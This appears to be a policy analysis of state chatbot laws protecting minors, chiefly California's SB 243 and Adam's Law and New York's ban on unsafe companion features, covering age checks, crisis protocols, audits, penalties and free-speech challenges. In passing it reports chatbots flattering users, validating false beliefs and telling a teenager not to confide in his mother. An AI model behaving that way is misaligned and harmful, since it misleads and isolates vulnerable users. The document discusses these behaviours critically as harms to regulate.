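Court orders can be very narrow. In April 2026, one order kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked. That may help the alleged victim, but it cannot stop the user from switching to another company's chatbot.

A state can win much broader changes, though it may take years. In January 2024, Iowa sued TikTok over how the company described the app's content, using the same consumer fraud law it now uses against OpenAI. The judge let the case continue but refused a temporary injunction, so TikTok did not have to change its conduct in the meantime, according to the Iowa District Court for Polk County's *Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Two years after Iowa filed the suit, the state's Supreme Court had only just ruled that the case could go forward, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Secures Another Victory Against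 TikTok* (2026).

Forty-two attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023, and their persistence brought results. In August 2026, Fortune reports, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and promised stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. But the promises bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

OpenAI now makes the same argument, calling for policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". It has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is right about the gap. Even a complete victory over OpenAI would leave Grok and Character.AI free to keep any feature a court made OpenAI remove. They could even gain users, if people who disliked OpenAI's new safeguards moved to a product with weaker ones.

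The ten states could also get ten different orders, or lose in some courts and win in others. OpenAI would then have a strong reason to settle with all of them at once. A settlement could contain every part of a binding standard, including a test for long conversations and an outside auditor. But its terms would depend on what the states' lawyers thought to ask for and what OpenAI would accept, and the two sides could negotiate without hearing from psychiatrists or ChatGPT users.

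## California's two chatbot laws

Unlike a suit against OpenAI, a statute can bind every chatbot company at once, and California has passed two. SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to make certain disclosures and maintain a crisis protocol. SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, adds many protections for users under 18, most of which take effect on July 1, 2027. Neither law sets a score that a chatbot must reach before its release.

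### SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires an operator to tell users that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The operator also may not offer the chatbot unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and publishes the details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or crisis text line. These rules cover users of all ages.

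When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the law also requires it to disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. An operator that doesn't know a user's age has none of these duties, and the law requires no reminder in chats shorter than three hours.

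From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they use, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and the total would be the same if 100 users had each received one referral. A rising total could mean that more users are in danger or only that the operator has become better at detecting them.

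Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the law a "Nothing Burger" that industry pressure had watered down, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. That is too harsh, because the law makes companies keep a crisis protocol that they could drop if it were voluntary. But it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check whether the protocol works.

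### Why Newsom vetoed a stricter bill

Child-safety groups had championed a different bill, AB 1064, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. It would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviors. Those listed in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) include encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, offering therapy without a professional's supervision, and putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety.

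Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, writing that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. His concern was reasonable. If a million children each received 20 replies a day, and one reply in ten million encouraged self-harm, the operator could expect two such replies a day. Offering even this very safe chatbot to children would have been illegal under the bill, because it would be foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm.

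A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, raised a related objection. It argued that weight-loss tips that help most users could encourage a teenager's eating disorder, and that the chatbot would have no information about the disorder unless the teenager mentioned it. The coalition also asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old's question about Santa Claus if it is not allowed to put a child's beliefs ahead of the facts.

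Adam's Law avoids the problem by requiring "reasonable measures to prevent" harmful replies, so an operator that takes such measures can comply even if its chatbot occasionally gives a harmful reply. But a family or prosecutor has to prove that the operator's measures were inadequate, not just that the chatbot gave the reply.

### An abandoned ballot measure

Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, next planned a ballot measure, and OpenAI had a rival one. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill, but on January 9, 2026, the two sides merged their proposals. Common Sense Media (2026) said the combined measure would require age assurance, give parents control over their children's use of AI, and ban advertising aimed at children. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) would also require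 independent audits, with reports to the state.

Other child-safety and civil society groups objected in an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure contained "numerous loopholes", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Loopholes in a ballot measure are hard to close because California's legislature generally cannot amend a voter-approved law unless the measure allows it or voters agree. Business groups also preferred the legislature, where "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table", in the words of CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted their campaign.

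Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, had introduced SB 1119 in February. He drafted it with Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, and Buffy Wicks, and they built on the ballot measure's framework. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) lists both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Children's Advocacy Institute among the early opponents. The institute later offered to support the bill if lawmakers strengthened it.

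Lawmakers amended the bill twice in its last two weeks, on August 17 and 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which relies on Politico's reporting, says the later amendments narrowed the situations in which families could sue. It also says Altman had tried to speak with Newsom that week, though a person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly. OpenAI's letter of support, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), has the same date as the later amendments. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have obtained the changes, but doesn't prove it.

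OpenAI had a commercial reason to support the bill by then, though that does not make the law a bad one. Ten days earlier it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, which already had parental controls and rules against romantic talk, so complying would cost OpenAI less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. The bill passed on August 31, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on September 10 along with 12 other bills on children's online safety, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

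### What changed after June

A comparison of the June draft with the signed text shows how much lawmakers changed over the summer.

| | June 25 draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to a linked parent | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any covered harm | After a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, unless the operator offers direct access to a crisis line instead |
| Past conversations | Deletion within 48 hours, unless a parent agrees to memory | Memory off by default, with exceptions from age 16 |
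| Push notifications | None during certain hours | None by default |
| Audits | Every year, under rules from the attorney general | Every two years, with no such rules |
| Full audit reports | To the attorney general, who could share them with researchers | To the attorney general only on request, for cause |
| Suits by families | For any violation that caused actual harm, with punitive damages | For some violations only, with no mention of punitive damages |

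The changes to parental notice, audits and lawsuits mostly favor operators. Lawmakers also dropped a yearly public report by the attorney general. But the privacy group Oakland Privacy had recommended audits every two years, and some changes strengthened the law. The list of forbidden behaviors grew to include romantic interest and encouraging a child to hide chatbot use. Dropping the 48-hour deletion rule also helps families, who would otherwise have lost the chats they need as evidence.

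The rule on sycophancy changed most. AB 1064 had targeted replies that put a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety, and the June draft targeted validation that served to optimize engagement. The signed law targets "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This is an improvement because an inspector can now judge a reply without knowing why the operator's model produced it. But a chatbot can agree with a false belief without praising anyone. If a teenager asked whether a neighbor's printer was spying on her and the chatbot calmly said yes, it would probably not break this rule.

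### Who must comply

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it is likely to cover some general-purpose products (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The law exempts customer service bots, certain video game characters and simple voice assistants. It also exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to staff.

Most of Adam's Law does not apply to an operator that bans children, though the operator must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared operators would ban children, and under Adam's Law a ban will still be the cheapest choice for many small companies. Teenagers who want a chatbot may then have to choose among a few large operators or use a product that doesn't comply with the law.

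### Checking ages

An operator has two options. It can determine each user's age, or it can give every user the protections it must give children.

Operators determine a user's age mainly from a signal sent by the user's device. Under a separate California law that starts in 2027, a parent can enter a child's age when setting up a phone or computer. The operating system or app store then sends each app one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. An operator that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age bracket, even if it ignores the signal. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the operator also counts as knowing it when the child uses the same service in other ways. The signal reveals little about the user, but it is only as accurate as the information on the device, so a child who borrows a parent's tablet may be identified as an adult.

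When there is no signal, as when someone opens a chatbot in a web browser, the operator must apply the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general proposed rules for that standard in May 2026. As Eichen and Leong describe them, the rules would let operators estimate age from a user's face, check government identification, or use a cryptographic method that confirms only whether someone is a minor. Asking users to state their age would not be enough.

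Face scans and identity checks pose a serious privacy risk because people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts. A leak that linked such conversations to a driver's license could be disastrous, and fear of a leak may discourage people from asking for help. Face scans can also misjudge age. If they wrongly classified 3% of an operator's 20 million adult users as children, 600,000 adults would face children's limits or have to prove their age another way. The cryptographic method is much better for privacy, provided that whoever first checks the user's age does not record where the user presents the proof.

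An operator that applies the protections to everyone avoids these checks, but it cannot lift the default time limits for an adult until it actually knows that the user is not a child. An operator with many paying adults will therefore almost certainly check ages.

### The risk assessment before release

From July 2027, an operator must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment covers four kinds of harm to a child:

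- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- illegal discrimination

The second category could leave out some of the children most at risk. A company might argue that only a child already prone to psychosis, not a reasonable child, would become delusional after a chatbot confirmed a conspiracy. Suicide and self-injury should count as physical harm, so this wording matters less for them.

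The operator must summarize the results of its tests for each harm, describe its methods, and cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running its own tests. It must then take and document reasonable measures to reduce the risks it finds. For each chatbot that children can use, it must also publish a child safety policy that explains these protections in general terms.

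Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to assess its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before releasing it, because the update changed the model's behavior enough to count as a substantial modification. But OpenAI's automated tests at the time did not measure sycophancy, and Adam's Law doesn't list it as something to test. A company that didn't think to test for it could have completed the assessment honestly and still released the update. The assessment would at least have left a document for a court to examine afterward.

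### Default limits and forbidden replies

Children who are allowed to use a companion chatbot start with four default settings:

- no persistent memory
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single session
- at most two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots

Only a parent with a linked account can change them. For a child under 16, the parent must also be able to turn off access altogether. The law sets no method for checking that the linked account belongs to a parent, so a determined teenager may try to create the account themselves.

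The memory rule has exceptions. Operators may keep information needed for the child's safety and remember the child's preferences. For users aged 16 and 17, the law appears to let operators turn memory on by default if they have effective controls to keep safeguards from weakening. These controls could prevent the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier conversations on risky topics, or limit how long conversations last. Adam Raine, who was 16, would have been in the group with the weaker default.

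In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) argues that memory helps ChatGPT recognize worrying patterns and apply safeguards consistently. OpenAI's tests of safety notes partly support this. But the law already exempts information needed for safety, so the argument does not justify remembering everything else. The stronger argument for general memory is that it lets a student continue a long project without explaining it again.

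The law also lists 14 behaviors that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent when a child is using the chatbot. Some are directly dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm, drinking or disordered eating, or discouraging the child from telling an adult about a safety concern. The chatbot may not engage in or depict sexual material with the child, or try to diagnose or treat the child unless it is a federally regulated medical device.

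Other items concern attachment. A chatbot may not claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. It also may not express romantic interest, claim a special understanding of the child, or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. The evidence for these items is reasonable but incomplete, because the chat-log study linked romance and claims of sentience to longer conversations but did not establish the cause. The remaining items include bans on discouraging breaks and on presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going.

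### When a child may be suicidal

The operator must have a crisis protocol that refers a child to a hotline or text line. If it determines that there is "a credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must notify the parent on a linked account, let the child connect directly to the 988 national crisis line or an equivalent service, or do both. If it notifies the parent, it must tell the child that it is doing so. It cannot choose this option if notifying the parent could put the child in serious danger.

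Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law lets an operator choose the crisis line instead, even if a parent's account is linked. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a child may be suicidal because of violence at home. But the rule on notifying parents already makes an exception for such cases, so it is hard to justify giving operators a general choice on this ground.

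The operator must try to notify a parent once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the chats. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and may not delete the account during that time. The same duty to keep records applies when the operator warns a parent, but apparently not when it offers a crisis line instead. If the operator offered only a crisis line and never learned what happened next, this rule would not stop it from deleting the chats.

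The crisis steps also apply only if the operator itself determines that a threat is imminent. A company whose software flags hundreds of messages that its staff never review might say it made no such determination. The steps also do not cover threats to others, so Adam's Law would not require an operator to warn anyone about a teenager planning a shooting.

### A 15-year-old's evening

Suppose a 15-year-old named Maya opens a chatbot app at 7:00 p.m. in October 2027 for help with chemistry. Her mother set up her phone, so the app receives a signal that she is between 13 and 15. It displays a notice that she is talking with AI. Memory is off, so the chatbot cannot bring up last night's conversation about a fight with her best friend. When she mentions that she wants new running shoes, the app may show her a labeled shoe advertisement, but it may not use the remark to build a profile of her.

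At 8:00 the one-hour limit ends Maya's session, and the app sends no notification to bring her back. But the law doesn't specify how long a break must last, so she can start another session at 8:05 if the operator allows it.

At 8:30 Maya writes that nobody else understands her. The operator's safeguards should keep the chatbot from answering that the two of them have a special bond. The chatbot can still reply kindly and ask whether she could talk to her mother or a school counselor. When she writes twenty minutes later that she does not want to be alive, the app must refer her to a crisis service. If the operator judges the threat credible and imminent, it must also warn her mother or offer Maya a direct connection to 988.

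At 9:05 Maya reaches the two-hour daily limit, which has no exception for a child in crisis. A careful operator would keep the crisis line on the screen and make sure she could reach a person, but an operator that applied the limit mechanically could cut her off 15 minutes after she said she wanted to die. She could then open another company's chatbot, which would have a separate two-hour limit and no information about what she had just written.

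If her mother learns what happened, she can report it to the operator, which has to accept reports from third parties. From 2028, she can also complain to the attorney general.

### Start dates and a six-month gap

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | SB 243 |
| January 1, 2027 | Adam's Law takes effect, including the duty to determine ages |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, default limits, crisis steps, forbidden behaviors, record keeping, and limits on advertising and data; SB 243's annual reports |
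| January 1, 2028 | The attorney general's public complaint system; deadline for operators to test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of existing chatbots from large operators |
| January 1, 2032 | End of the audit exemption for operators with revenue below $500 million |

Adam's Law leaves a six-month gap in California's chatbot rules for minors, apparently by mistake. It deletes SB 243's three rules for known minors when it takes effect in January 2027, but their replacements start in July. During those months, the state's chatbot laws will not require break reminders for minors or measures against sexually explicit replies to them, though the crisis protocol for all users remains in force. Most large operators will probably keep their existing protections. Lawmakers could close the gap by delaying the deletion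 until July.

### Penalties

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If an operator failed to apply the time limits to 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million for a negligent violation or $150 million for an intentional one. For a company with yearly revenue of $500 million, that would be 10% or 30% of revenue. Two separate violations affecting the same children could double the penalty.

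These penalties are a strong deterrent for failures that affect many children, but a weak one when a failure affects only one child. If a court found a single negligent violation in the case of a child who died, the civil penalty could not exceed $5,000, and the family's own lawsuit would matter much more.

A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over violations of the rules on crisis protocols, default settings, AI notices, forbidden behaviors and other safeguards. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and a financial loss must exceed $1,000. Families cannot use this right to sue over a missing risk assessment, a failed age check or deleted records. They can still bring ordinary claims for negligence or defective design, as the Raines have done. An operator's failure to assess risks could be useful evidence in such a case.

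### Audits of procedures

Existing chatbots need their first independent audit by January 1, 2029, a year and a half after the main duties begin, and another every two years after that. The auditor must be external, have no financial interest in the operator, and receive the same pay whatever the result. The lead auditor certifies the report under penalty of perjury. If another bill, AB 1405, is law by the start of 2027, an alternative version of the audit section applies. It omits these rules about auditors, presumably because AB 1405 would supply its own.

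The auditor reports whether the operator has "established and adhered to policies and practices" to comply. The report must describe any tests of the operator's safeguards, but the auditor does not have to run new ones. This kind of audit can catch a company that ignores its own rules, but it is much less likely to catch one whose rules are inadequate. For example, if an operator's policy is to test 500 short conversations about suicide before each release, an auditor could confirm that it ran all 500 and followed its procedure for failures, while the chatbot still gave dangerous advice in the third hour of a real conversation.

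Updates are another weakness. Between regular audits, an update needs a new audit only if the operator's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update looked good, so a similar mistake would probably not trigger an audit.

The $500 million exemption applies only to audits, so small operators still have to assess risks and protect children. Exempting small companies from expensive audits may keep them in the market, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. The platform that Sewell Setzer used sold at auction for a little over $32 million, so its new owner is very unlikely to reach the threshold soon. If the owner let minors back into open-ended chat, it could go without an independent audit until 2032.

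The public will see little of what auditors find. The operator itself writes a high-level summary for its website and a longer one for the attorney general. An officer confirms that the longer one is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can request the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential. There is a case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how testers defeated a safeguard would help others defeat it. The June draft handled this better by letting approved researchers see the reports under confidentiality agreements.

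### Vague terms and free speech

Some forbidden behaviors, such as claiming to be human, are easy to recognize, but others will cause disputes. "I'm here whenever you want to talk" could be ordinary politeness or could encourage a lonely child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Advice to put ice on a sprained ankle might count as treatment. A cautious operator could respond by making its chatbot cold and unhelpful whenever a child mentions a feeling or a symptom, which would drive some children to worse products. Official examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies would reduce this risk, but the law does not require the attorney general to write any.

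Operators may also challenge the list under the First Amendment. A ban on excessive praise regulates what a chatbot writes, unlike limits on time and notifications, which regulate how the product works. The Assembly committee's staff argued that a state may restrict AI output that no human chose to express. They also acknowledged a counterargument from the law professor Eugene Volokh and colleagues that a model's replies may convey the ideas of a small group of people who carefully shaped them. OpenAI's published rules for how its models should treat teenagers could support this counterargument.

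The staff added that the bill mostly covered content that a human adult would probably face criminal or civil liability for saying to a child. This is true of sexual messages and encouragement of suicide, but not of flattery, since an adult can legally overpraise a child. The broader items on the list are therefore easier to challenge. If a court struck them down, the rest of the law could survive because a clause keeps the valid parts in force.

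### Little protection for adults

Adam's Law gives adults almost nothing unless an operator chooses to protect everyone. Adults keep SB 243's notice, crisis protocol and right to sue. Yet six of the first eight plaintiffs or victims in the coordinated California cases were adults, as were Stein-Erik Soelberg, Bowen Wan and Scott Winters. SB 243 would have done little for Allan Brooks, because he knew he was talking to a machine and his complaint centers on a false mathematical discovery.

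Lawmakers have good reasons to treat adults differently. A one-hour limit would unreasonably restrict a 40-year-old writing a novel, and many adults would resent a chatbot that reported their conversations to relatives. But Oakland Privacy asked lawmakers to extend the bill to all users, and parts of it could easily apply to adults. Testing for dangerous medical advice or delusional replies before release would not restrict any adult's choices. It would also help people who have just turned 18, who lose the protections of Adam's Law early in the period when psychosis typically begins, from the late teens to the mid-twenties.

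## New York's list of forbidden features and the choices of other governments

Adam's Law asks operators to take reasonable measures against harmful replies to children. New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, is stricter. It bars operators from offering children a chatbot with any of a dozen listed features, and taking reasonable measures is no defense. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), James Steyer of Common Sense Media, who had dismissed California's first chatbot law, called this one "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country".

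Steyer was praising a law that his own group, Common Sense Media, had helped to write. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed the bill with the group and the state attorney general's office, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Tech and business groups opposed it, but the Assembly passed it unanimously, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports.

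### The twelve features

The signed text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers design features that do any of the following "at any point" in a conversation:

1. suggest that the chatbot is a person or character, real or fictional, who is human, alive or able to feel human emotions
2. claim or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
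3. present personal opinions or emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them
4. engage in flattery or sycophancy
5. raise the user's emotions without being asked
6. use health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session
7. deceive minors about the chatbot being a machine without feelings
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general lists in regulations
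9. endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol misuse
10. encourage the user to keep the chats secret, withdraw from others or avoid seeking help
11. put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
12. produce or facilitate sexually explicit material

The law applies to any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, so it almost certainly covers ChatGPT. It exempts internal business tools. It also exempts customer service bots and research or technical assistants, but only if they cannot discuss anything else, so it covers a homework helper that can also chat about a pupil's weekend.

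The list would forbid several replies in the Raines' complaint. Telling Adam it was wise not to open up to his mother discourages a child from seeking help from an appropriate adult. "You're not invisible to me" implies a personal relationship. The first item would have kept Sewell Setzer from talking to a Daenerys character, whatever she said, because she is a fictional human. It would also stop a history app from letting a class interview a simulated Abraham Lincoln.

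The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave June 1 instead and warns that the governor's approval memo could change the date.

### What the legislature removed

The first version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have barred chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". The signed law sensibly drops that rule, since a child can be told plainly that "I" refers to a machine. It also bars all flattery, while the first version barred it only when the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety.

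Two other changes weakened the bill. The January version covered replies that facilitate "substantial physical harm to others", but the signed law does not. A chatbot that helped a 16-year-old plan a school shooting might therefore break none of the twelve rules unless it also flattered the teenager or urged secrecy.

The January version also let injured people sue. If a user harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would presume that the chatbot had caused or contributed to the injury unless the company showed otherwise. In a case like the Raines', OpenAI would have had to prove that its product did not contribute to the harm. Under the signed law, only the attorney general can enforce the list, and families must rely on ordinary claims such as negligence, in which they have the burden of proof.

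### Flattery, opinions and secrecy

The law does not define flattery, opinion or secrecy. Applying the terms to sample replies shows how much a court or the attorney general will have to decide about what they cover.

| | Clearly barred | Clearly allowed | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | "You're far smarter than your teachers." | "Your second step is right, but the third has a sign error." | "I'm proud of you for telling me that." |
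| Opinions | "I think your mother is being unfair to you." | "Critics disagreed about the film. Some found it too long." | "Your second draft is better because it opens with the main point." |
| Secrecy | "Don't tell your parents about our chats." | "You could show this conversation to your school counselor." | "If your father might hurt you, don't let him see this chat. Here is a hotline." |

*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the disputed example of flattery to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI. A counselor might use the same words to encourage a frightened child to keep talking. But the words also claim an emotion, so they could break the first rule even if they are not flattery.

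The comment on the second draft is a judgment without an "I think". The law bars outputs "framed as" the chatbot's personal opinions, so an operator could probably comply by dropping the personal framing and keeping the judgment. If so, the rule would do little to reduce a chatbot's influence. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery swayed people about equally whether they thought a person or a machine had written it, which suggests that the judgment matters more than its apparent source.

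In the disputed reply about secrecy, the chatbot literally tells a child to hide a chat. The advice is good, but the law has no exception for a child in danger at home. The operator's best argument would be that the chatbot is directing the child to help, and that the rule is meant to protect a child's access to help. The attorney general, whom the law allows to make rules, could remove much of this doubt by publishing sample replies.

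Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the broad wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". As with Adam's Law, this uncertainty could lead operators to make their chatbots curt with upset children. That would affect many children, because young people often turn to chatbots when upset. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a June RAND study which found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

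### A peanut allergy and a suicidal child

The memory rule could make a chatbot less safe. In another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The rule might bar the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn the child.

The same problem arises with suicide. OpenAI's safety notes carry warning signs from one chat into the next, and in the company's own tests the notes made replies safer. New York's law, read literally, would forbid them for minors because they use information about a child's mental health from a previous session. Adam's Law avoids this by letting operators keep information needed for the child's safety. New York should add the same exception.

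The fifth rule creates a smaller difficulty. It lets a chatbot answer a child who says that life is pointless, but asking "Are you all right?" after a strange question about medication could count as raising emotions unprompted. New York's 2025 law on AI companions, which remains in force, requires a crisis protocol for all users, so an operator could argue that a safety question is part of that protocol.

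### Adults get the child's version first

An operator may offer the twelve features to a New Yorker only if it has used an approved method to determine that the person is not a minor and does not actually know that the person is one. An adult who has not passed an age check therefore gets a chatbot without those features.

The operator must offer more than one method of checking whether a user is a minor. At least one must work without government identification or let the user remain anonymous to the operator. A user's own statement counts only if the user claims to be a minor. The operator must delete the information it collects for the check immediately afterward, unless another law requires keeping it.

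If a sound method of checking age mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult, the operator has probably complied, because it does not actually know the user's age. The child can then use every feature the law classifies as unsafe. If the child later mentions being in tenth grade, the operator might be considered to know that the user is a minor, but the law does not settle whether a company knows what a user has written in a chat.

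This arrangement accidentally gives adults some protection. Until he verified his age, a 48-year-old like Allan Brooks would be entitled to a chatbot that does not flatter him.

### How much a violation could cost

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, the return of profits, and court orders to stop the violations. She can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of any algorithm trained on it. The law does not mention "shutting down the chatbot," which ABC News lists among the possible penalties, but a judge could achieve much the same result by barring an operator from offering the product in New York until it complies.

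Having to destroy a model would be a far heavier penalty for a large company than a fine, since training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But the power covers only models trained on data the company obtained unlawfully, so a company could keep a model that learned to flatter from lawfully collected ratings.

The size of the fines depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose 200,000 children in New York each receive 20 replies a day, and one reply in 100,000 is flattering. That makes 40 flattering replies a day, or up to $1 million in daily penalties if each one is a violation. An operator would answer that the law bans design features, and that an accidental sentence is not a design feature. This reading is reasonable, but the words "at any point" count against it. Because the law sets no permitted failure rate, an operator cannot know in advance how reliable its chatbot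 has to be.

### The free-speech objection

Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns and could force companies to restrict tutoring tools, Brinsa reports. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council made similar complaints about an earlier draft and said the draft would effectively ban minors from useful products.

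A law that restricts speech because of its content usually survives only if the state proves that it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court used this test to strike down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state had studies linking the games to aggression, but the court said they showed correlation at best. New York would have stronger evidence on flattery because Cheng and colleagues ran controlled experiments, though their participants were not suicidal children. The evidence that emotional language from chatbots harms children is mostly correlational or comes from lawsuits.

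New York can reply that people wrote the games in *Brown*, while a language model's sentences may not express anyone's ideas. Judge Conway took this doubt seriously in the Setzer case without resolving it. New York can also point out that courts have become more willing to accept online restrictions meant to protect children. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for an Ohio law restricting minors on social media. Techdirt's *Netchoice stories*, which condemns both rulings, attributes the Ohio decision to a "moral panic".

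The pornography ruling gives New York only limited help. States have long had the power to keep sexual material from children, and age checks were a way to enforce that limit, but states have no general power to keep opinions from children. New York would therefore find it easy to defend its rules on sexual content and probably those on encouraging suicide, but much harder to defend a ban on telling a 17-year-old which of two poems is better. If a court strikes down the ban on opinions, the other rules could survive, because the law has a clause that preserves whatever rules remain.

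No court challenge to the law is known. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued New York on November 13 over a separate law requiring warnings on social media. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, accuses the state of forcing services to act as its mouthpieces. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court has blocked a similar law in Colorado. Those suits concern messages that companies must display, so they bear more on the notices that many chatbot laws require than on New York's list of forbidden features. Even so, the factual notice "you are talking to an AI" is easier to defend than a disputed claim about mental health.

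### Connecticut, Oregon and Colorado

Legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve state laws that had passed by September, before Hochul and Newsom signed their newest ones. All twelve require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a crisis protocol, but their other requirements differ considerably.

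| Law | Distinctive rule | Whom the rule protects |
|---|---|---|
| New York (2026) | No listed unsafe features | Minors, and adults who have not passed an age check |
| Connecticut | No companion chatbot for minors if it is foreseeably capable of listed harms | Minors |
| Oregon | Clinical best practice must guide the response to continuing suicidal thoughts | All users |
| Colorado | Commercially reasonable methods of estimating age | Minors |
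| Washington | No chatbot may expressly claim to be human | All users |

Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the product "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. The rule resembles the California bill that Newsom vetoed because he feared it could lead to a total ban.

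This wording could discourage testing. A company that finds three dangerous replies in a million simulated conversations has written proof that its chatbot is capable of harm, while one that runs only a hundred and finds none can say it did not foresee any harm. A court could hold that a reasonable company would have tested more, but the law would work better if it stated how much testing is enough.

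Oregon's rule addresses the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT gave Adam crisis resources and then carried on as before. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the operator must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practices and expertise, and giving a hotline number again would probably not qualify.

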